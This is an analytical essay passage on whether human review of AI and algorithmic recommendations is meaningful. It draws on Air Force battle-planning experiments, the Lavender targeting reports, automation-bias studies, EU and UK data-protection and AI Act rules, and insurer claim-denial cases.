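In the second experiment, in July 2025, the tools chose weapons to use against given targets. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as failing to include the right sensor for the weather. Ohlund gave a more favorable assessment in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH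 wargame*, saying the software made errors about as often as people did. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and he said one correction would have raised the figure above 90%.

The third experiment, in September 2025, required complete courses of action, for example to protect a disabled ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press release by Henley, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid. The release also reports that the tools needed less than a minute, which would be about 95% less time than people took, so the speed figures are only rough.

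Ohlund told Breaking Defense about several weaknesses in the comparison (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). People and AI received the same briefing of about 20 pages, ranging from the commander's aims to spreadsheets of missile performance. But the developers of the best tool had first reformatted all the data for their software. The people had to remember the briefing under stress that the organisers deliberately created, and many were working outside their specialty. One had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

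The comparison also favours the AI because it sets the best of seven teams' tools, chosen after the results were known, against people in general. Experienced planners probably achieve far more than 48% on familiar problems. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

DASH 3's bigger limitation for a decision room is that it compared two ways of making plans but did not test whether people can catch a machine's bad plan. Someone who struggles to devise a valid plan in 19 minutes might still recognise a flaw in one, but a person with no experience of electronic warfare probably wouldn't notice that the AI had chosen the wrong jammer.

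A list of plans does make one human mistake less costly. In a decision with two options, a person who rejects correct advice ends up with the wrong answer, but here she can take the next plan. Suppose each plan fails with probability *e*, independently of the others. An officer looks at the first plan and rejects it with probability *d* if it is bad and *f* if it is good. After a rejection, she takes the second plan without checking it. Then

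chance of a valid plan = (1 − *e*) × [1 + *e*(*d* − *f*)]

This is better than the tool's own 1 − *e* whenever *d* is greater than *f*, so any ability to tell good plans from bad ones helps. If *e* is 3%, *d* is 50% and *f* is 5%, she ends up with a valid plan 98.3% of the time, compared with 97% for the tool alone. In a two-option decision, the same values would reduce accuracy to below 94%.

That advantage disappears if the plans share the same errors. A tool that leaves out cloud cover will probably leave it out of all ten plans, so an officer who rejects the first plan gets the same flaw in the second. To avoid it, she has to realise that the flaw comes from the tool and plan without it.

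More plans are also harder to check. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a person would need 50 minutes to look through the solutions to one problem. In practice, she will read only the top of a ranked list and miss a better plan in 40th place. Some tools gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident, but that doesn't show that they chose better plans.

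An earlier exercise came closer to the right test. *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025) describes a June 2025 exercise in which targeting teams made their own choices without relying on an AI application, while observers compared those choices with its recommendations. The application was part of the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to find and select targets. Henley writes that the differences highlighted the strengths of human judgement, but gives no figures, and a difference alone doesn't show whether the team or the AI was right. To find out, the Air Force could insert flawed plans among the AI's recommendations and count how many the teams reject, as researchers in Pakistan did with medical advice.

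In the latest DASH, which the Air Force described in September 2026, the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation, so an attack could be permissible when the software proposed it and forbidden a minute later. This would have been a good opportunity to measure how often crews catch forbidden plans. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, reports that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up operators' mental capacity, but does not say how many forbidden plans the crews caught.

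### Lavender and approval in 20 seconds

The best-known account of people approving AI-generated targets comes from Gaza. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. According to one source, people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, checking only that the person was male.

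An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour. The table compares this pace with longer reviews, assuming that people read about 240 words a minute. The last column gives rough estimates of the checks each review would allow.

| Time per decision | Decisions per hour | Words an officer could read | Checks that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 80 | The suspect's recorded sex, a missing entry, the date of the last report |
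| 90 seconds | 40 | 360 | A short summary of the evidence, whether two sources give the same location |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 2,400 | Some original messages or images, a question to a colleague |
| 1 hour | 1 | 14,400 | Whether the phone really belongs to the suspect, who else may be in the building |

Checking a suspect's sex catches only one kind of error. Suppose 18 of the 180 names are wrong, and 3 of those 18 are women. The officer removes only the three women. Her overrides are all correct and improve the machine's list, but her catch rate is only 17%. The other 15 people stay on the list because nothing she can see in 20 seconds distinguishes, for example, a militant from a man who bought the militant's old phone. To spend ten minutes on each name at the same overall rate, the army would need 30 officers instead of one.

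The Israeli military rejects this description. In a reply to the *Guardian*, it called Lavender simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

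These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF describes what its rules require and Abraham's sources describe what officers did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis, finds them at least partly consistent and raises the question of whether anyone analysed a target after the machine first assessed it. A 20-second approval would be unremarkable if an analyst had already spent a day on the file, but if nobody had, those 20 seconds were the entire human review.

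Other evidence is mixed. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an Israeli intelligence officer who said it was "not feasible at all" for a human to review every AI-generated target. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite later reporting and conclude that the early claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. Records of which documents officers opened, for how long, and how many names they rejected would settle much of the argument.

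If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision came before any officer looked at a name. Suppose 1,000 men meet a strict standard of confidence, including 50 civilians, and 3,000 meet a looser one, including 450 civilians. A commander who chooses the looser standard adds 400 civilians to the list without reviewing any individual cases. The commander may have plenty of time to consider that choice and meaningful control over the number of errors, but the officers who later approve the names one at a time can do little to undo it.

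### Whether soldiers trust machines too much

A short review is especially risky if people tend to accept whatever the machine recommends. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this tendency with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target in an invented scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Comparing the two kinds of adviser can separate trust in machines from trust in advice generally, which the trial of flawed medical advice in Pakistan could not do.

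People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a brief introduction to AI could lead sceptical soldiers to trust it too much. But the study compared different people at one time, so it can't show that learning about AI causes this change.

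Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it. The cadets answered in May 2025, about two years or more after the public, and AI had become much more familiar by then. They were also volunteers taking a 12-minute survey with no lives at stake. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

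*Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026, *AI for Military Support*), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust the algorithm rather than rubber-stamp its recommendations, especially when a strike could cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this distrust.

The finding is hard to reconcile with Abraham's report, but both could be accurate. Participants in an experiment don't have a queue of names to clear or a superior who wants more targets. An officer may distrust a system and still approve 180 names an hour if the job requires it. Distrust can also lead people to override correct advice.

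Rejecting correct advice can be disastrous. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A crew with automation bias would have accepted it and not fired.

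### Missiles that leave 90 seconds

Taking time to check can itself be dangerous in air defence. Saif Al Dhaheri, director of the United Arab Emirates' National Operations Center, says in Khaleej Times' *People make the call* (2026) that response teams often had just 90 seconds to act during missile and drone threats, while watching several systems at once and making sure they missed nothing. He wants command rooms to filter risks and handle minor responses automatically, so that people can concentrate on decisions with serious consequences. If operators first had to find an incoming missile among hundreds of radar tracks, they would have less time to decide how to respond.

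The same article mentions operators who delayed an interception because there were civilians below. It doesn't say where this happened or how long the operators had, but the example suggests that people can exercise real judgement under pressure if the question is narrow. These operators knew there were people below and had to choose between firing and waiting, without having to work out who was a militant. But if six missiles arrive together and one operator has 90 seconds for all of them, she has 15 seconds for each.

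Air defence crews have to decide before an incoming missile hits. When an army selects suspected militants to attack, it often sets its own time limit by deciding how many names its officers should review. Some of these decisions are also urgent, such as when a suspect is about to launch a rocket, but the need to stop an incoming missile doesn't justify a 20-second review of a man asleep at home.

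Kahn and colleagues report that, using Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively to give senior commanders information within minutes instead of hours or days. This helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

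Faster software does not have to mean less human control. Suppose a team has ten hours and spends 55 minutes collecting information about each target and 5 minutes checking it. It can process ten targets. If software cuts the collection time to 1 minute, the team has three choices:

| Targets in ten hours | Time to check each target |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59 minutes |
| 100 | 5 minutes |
| 300 | 1 minute |

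The first choice uses all the saved time for checking. The second keeps the original standard of checking for ten times as many targets, and the third reduces each check to a glance. The same software allows all three, so how much control people have depends largely on how many targets commanders ask for.

*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a *Financial Times* column carried by The Straits Times, raises concerns about the last of these. It questions how much control people can realistically have when an attack that used to take hours takes minutes or seconds, and warns that an illusion of control can be more dangerous than a clear absence of control. Abraham's account of Lavender fits that warning, while the operators who delayed an interception are a counterexample. The speed of the targeting cycle in the Iran war is public, but the time officers spent checking each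 target is not, so outsiders can't tell which of these two cases it resembled.

### What "appropriate" human judgement means

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and US policy sets no minimum time for a decision. American diplomats have explained at the United Nations that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. In their interpretation, people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to control it manually.

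This makes sense for air defence. A commander could decide in advance which area to protect and which kinds of object a system may shoot down, and so exercise judgement without approving each interception. The directive is less useful for a system like Lavender because it applies to weapons. It would probably not cover a database that suggests names to an officer who then orders a strike with an ordinary bomb, even if the officer accepted every suggestion.

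A separate international declaration on military AI does cover people who only approve the use of such systems. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It urges states to train these people well enough to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Training is useful, but even an expert can read only about 80 words in 20 seconds.

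The distinction between fully autonomous weapons and those under human control was one source of a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US government, according to The Straits Times. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would prevent machines from attacking without human approval. But it would treat the operator who held fire because of civilians below the same as an officer who approves 180 names an hour, since a person makes the final decision in both cases. To distinguish between them, a rule would have to specify which evidence an officer must examine before approving a strike and limit how many strikes she may approve in an hour.

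## What the law requires of the person who decides

Laws on civilian decisions use general terms such as "solely", "effectively" and "meaningful", and rarely specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case or how many she may approve in an hour. Courts and regulators have to work out what these terms mean for a reviewer with a queue of recommendations to clear.

In the European Union, two provisions matter most. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. An organisation can comply with one and break the other, as these ways of screening job applicants show.

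| Arrangement | Solely automated (Article 22)? | Effective oversight (Article 14)? |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects applicants and nobody watches it | Yes | No |
| Software rejects applicants, while trained staff watch for faults and can stop it | Yes | Possibly |
| A recruiter judges every application but doesn't know the software's weaknesses | No | Probably not |
| A recruiter judges every application, knows the weaknesses and can overrule the software | No | Probably |

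In the second arrangement, staff can stop a faulty system, but nobody judges the individual applicant. In the third, a person judges each applicant but doesn't know about the software's faults, such as scoring foreign degrees too low.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two kinds of human oversight by what happens if the person does nothing. If a recruiter has to approve each result, no decision is made without her. If staff only monitor the software, it carries on unless they step in. Baum and Laux argue that a reviewer who approves everything can satisfy the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires monitoring that works. A well-prepared monitor may therefore protect people better than a reviewer who approves results without checking them.

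Regulators have interpreted Article 22 more strictly than this suggests. In a 2019 post, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) described guidance from itself and its European counterparts that requires reviewers to weigh up a recommendation, rather than make a token gesture, and to have the authority to go against it. Article 14 specifically mentions systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers, so it also covers people who act as gates.

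### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the person has not objected. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

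In the simplest violations, no person reviews the decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts over low ratings or suspected fraud, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed.

The rule is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another makes the formal decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the scores to banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It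 also said its clients made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that defence. It held that the GDPR's concept of a "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated score, and everyone agreed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The Court also held that the score itself significantly affected OQ, relying on a finding by the German court handling her case that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is already an automated decision, even though the lender formally decides later.

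The Court was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. OQ would be unable to demand the details from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The lender would be unable to provide them, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA reaches its scores.

The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the Court left the German court to decide whether national law contains a valid exception. The Court didn't ban credit scores or say how often a lender has to follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of what lenders do, so a score that lenders treat as one factor among many could lead to a different result.

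A high rate of agreement doesn't show how much a score changes decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If loan officers who couldn't see the scores would have refused 90 of the same people because of their income and debts, the score changed five outcomes. If they would have refused only 30, it changed 65. The Dane County judge agreed with most of the recommendations without having seen them. But an applicant can't test what her bank would have decided without the score, and a court that required her to prove it would rarely find a violation.

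### The duties in Article 14

The AI Act approaches the problem from the design of the system. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a developer must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
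- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and employee evaluation, they apply from 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *Automated Decision-Making*). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

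The list in Article 14 is much more specific than the US military's demand for "appropriate levels" of human judgment. Its weakness is that it mainly specifies what the developer's system must make possible, while the organisation that uses the system sets the staffing, targets and deadlines. A developer can provide a clear display and an override button to an employer who then gives each recruiter 400 applications a day. Article 26 requires the user organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it doesn't specify how much time they need.

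Being aware of automation bias may not help much either. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had trained for this, and still did much worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, so a developer could add a warning about over-reliance and an employer could run a course on it without either finding out.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people, just as a second radiologist adds little if both raise the same false alarms. National or EU lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In those settings, a wrong match can lead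 to an arrest or a deportation.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but rewrote Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22A of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

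The new definition makes rubber-stamping easier to challenge, but the UK also relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a "right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may generally automate significant decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

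The ICO says in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, that a person must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most of the employers it spoke to believed that their hiring managers met this standard, because the managers reviewed scores and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence suggested that many rejections were solely automated.

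In the ICO's case study, software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though she clicked on each one, because she used her judgement only on the candidates with better scores.

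Average review times can hide this. Suppose the manager reviews 500 applicants, spending five minutes on each of 50 green candidates and five seconds on each of the other 450. Her average is almost 35 seconds, about seven times what she spent on a typical rejected candidate. An auditor needs the review times for rejections alone and a record of what the manager opened.

An employer also can't point to the staff who chose what the software should look for. They made that choice long before any particular candidate applied, so they couldn't influence what happened to her.

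The timing of human review also has legal consequences. Hogan Lovells distinguishes human involvement, which happens while an organisation is making a decision, from human intervention, which is a safeguard after an automated one. If the involvement is meaningful, the automated-decision rules do not apply, and the person affected loses the safeguards those rules provide. That is reasonable if a recruiter really considered the candidate's application. If the recruiter only clicked to approve the result, the candidate is entitled to the safeguards, but an employer who wrongly believes a human made the decision will not offer them.

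The ICO published draft guidance on these requirements in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In August 2026, Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) expected a final version that summer and a statutory code in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, which they don't have to do with ordinary guidance. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that declare particular kinds of human involvement meaningful or not. Such regulations could count a routine click as a human decision, or set stricter rules that settle cases that now depend on the ICO's interpretation.

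### Health-insurance denials in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and disputes over health insurance show what human review can look like without one. A patient's doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment in advance (prior authorization) or sends a claim afterwards. Software may compare the request with the insurer's rules or with a prediction of what the patient needs. If the software recommends a denial on medical grounds, the case goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer. The medical director can accept the recommendation, approve the request or ask for more information.

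The medical director usually hasn't examined the patient, so the treating doctor, who is outside the room, has much of the exclusive information. The director can get some of it by reading the medical records or calling the treating doctor, but both take time.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, enough time to read about five words.

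Cigna replied that the process used simple software to match codes, not AI, and that it applied after treatment, so it didn't stop anyone from getting care. But patients could still receive a bill. The short review time is strong evidence that the doctors' judgement had almost no effect on the result. It doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, since the software may have matched the codes correctly.

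The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in 2023, allege that the company used a prediction tool called nH Predict to cut off older patients' care after a hospital stay, overriding their doctors. UnitedHealth says that the tool is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed and dismissed others, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

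The news site STAT reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. If so, the employees who managed these cases could disagree with a prediction, but they would miss their target if they did so often. They might have met two of the four requirements set out by Sterz and colleagues, the power to intervene and the knowledge to do it well, but their employer would have given them a reason not to intervene.

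Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial of a claim or prior authorization on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. That includes recommendations from software too simple to count as AI.

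A 1.2-second approval seems very unlikely to comply. A one-minute approval would be harder to challenge, because the statute sets no minimum time and the word "solely" could allow a reviewer who adds very little. To enforce the statute, the state would need to know which records the director opened, how many denials she reviewed that day and whether other doctors agreed with her decisions.

The law covers only denials, so insurers can still automate the approvals that patients want. It also limits the harm a mistaken reviewer can do. If a reviewer wrongly overrides a recommended denial, the insurer pays for care it didn't have to cover, but the patient doesn't lose needed treatment.

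### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm even when organisations follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they require people to do things the evidence suggests they can't. People struggle to judge an algorithm's quality and to tell which of its recommendations to reject. Green calls such policies "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). A government agency can point to its reviewers to justify adopting a flawed system, then blame them when it fails.

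Wilson and colleagues compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They say the law gives organisations an incentive to claim that a person took part, because they may escape some rules by doing so. The employers in the ICO's study did something similar, though many seem to have believed what they said.

Green would shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests this could be a promising approach for European policy.

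His claim about what people can do is too sweeping. Call workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow miscalculated scores, and the Dane County judge set needless bail for non-white people less often than the formula would have. But his proposal doesn't depend on people always failing, because it only requires an agency to provide evidence that its own reviewers can succeed. A county with Allegheny's results might pass such a review, while an insurer whose doctors spend 1.2 seconds on a case would have no evidence to offer.

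Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes systems in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

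Data protection law counters this to some extent. Arnold & Porter explain that the organisation that uses a score to decide about people is responsible for complying and can't pass that responsibility to the software's vendor. In the UK, it can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The hiring manager who glanced at the red candidates doesn't pay that fine, but her employer can say it trained her to review every score and she didn't, and may discipline her without reducing the number of applications she has to handle. Elish's criticism applies more to HB 2175 because it requires independent judgment from the medical director, who may have no say over the length of the queue.

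Defenders of human review can accept much of this and still want a person to decide. Rules and models can't cover every case, and somebody has to notice, for example, that an applicant stopped working because she was caring for a dying parent. A person can also give reasons for a decision and reconsider it if the person affected brings new facts. A reviewer can provide these benefits even without catching more errors than they introduce.

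The SCHUFA case only partly supports the argument about reasons. If an employee at the lender had refused OQ's loan, he still could not have explained the score, because SCHUFA kept its method of calculation secret. The Court treated the score itself as a decision, which gave OQ a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" from SCHUFA. A human decision-maker can give reasons only if she has them, so a rule that requires her signature without giving her access to the reasoning does little for the person affected.

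The insurance cases give better support to appeals. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients win more than 90% of their appeals, which suggests that people who look at a case again often reach a different answer. The 90% figure isn't the error rate for all denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so a right to human review that sick people must request corrects very few mistakes. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, 1,000 of them wrong. At those rates, 20 patients appeal and 18 win, which leaves 982 wrongful denials even if every successful appeal was justified.

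Testing a system before adoption would help many more people. An insurer could have independent doctors review 500 recommended denials with the full medical records, and an error rate near 10% would be a reason not to use the system. But if the system improved until only 2% of its recommended denials were wrong, and a regulator approved it, 300,000 denials would still include 6,000 mistakes. No one could tell from the approval which patients were affected, and those patients would still need a doctor with the time to read their records and the freedom to reverse the denial.
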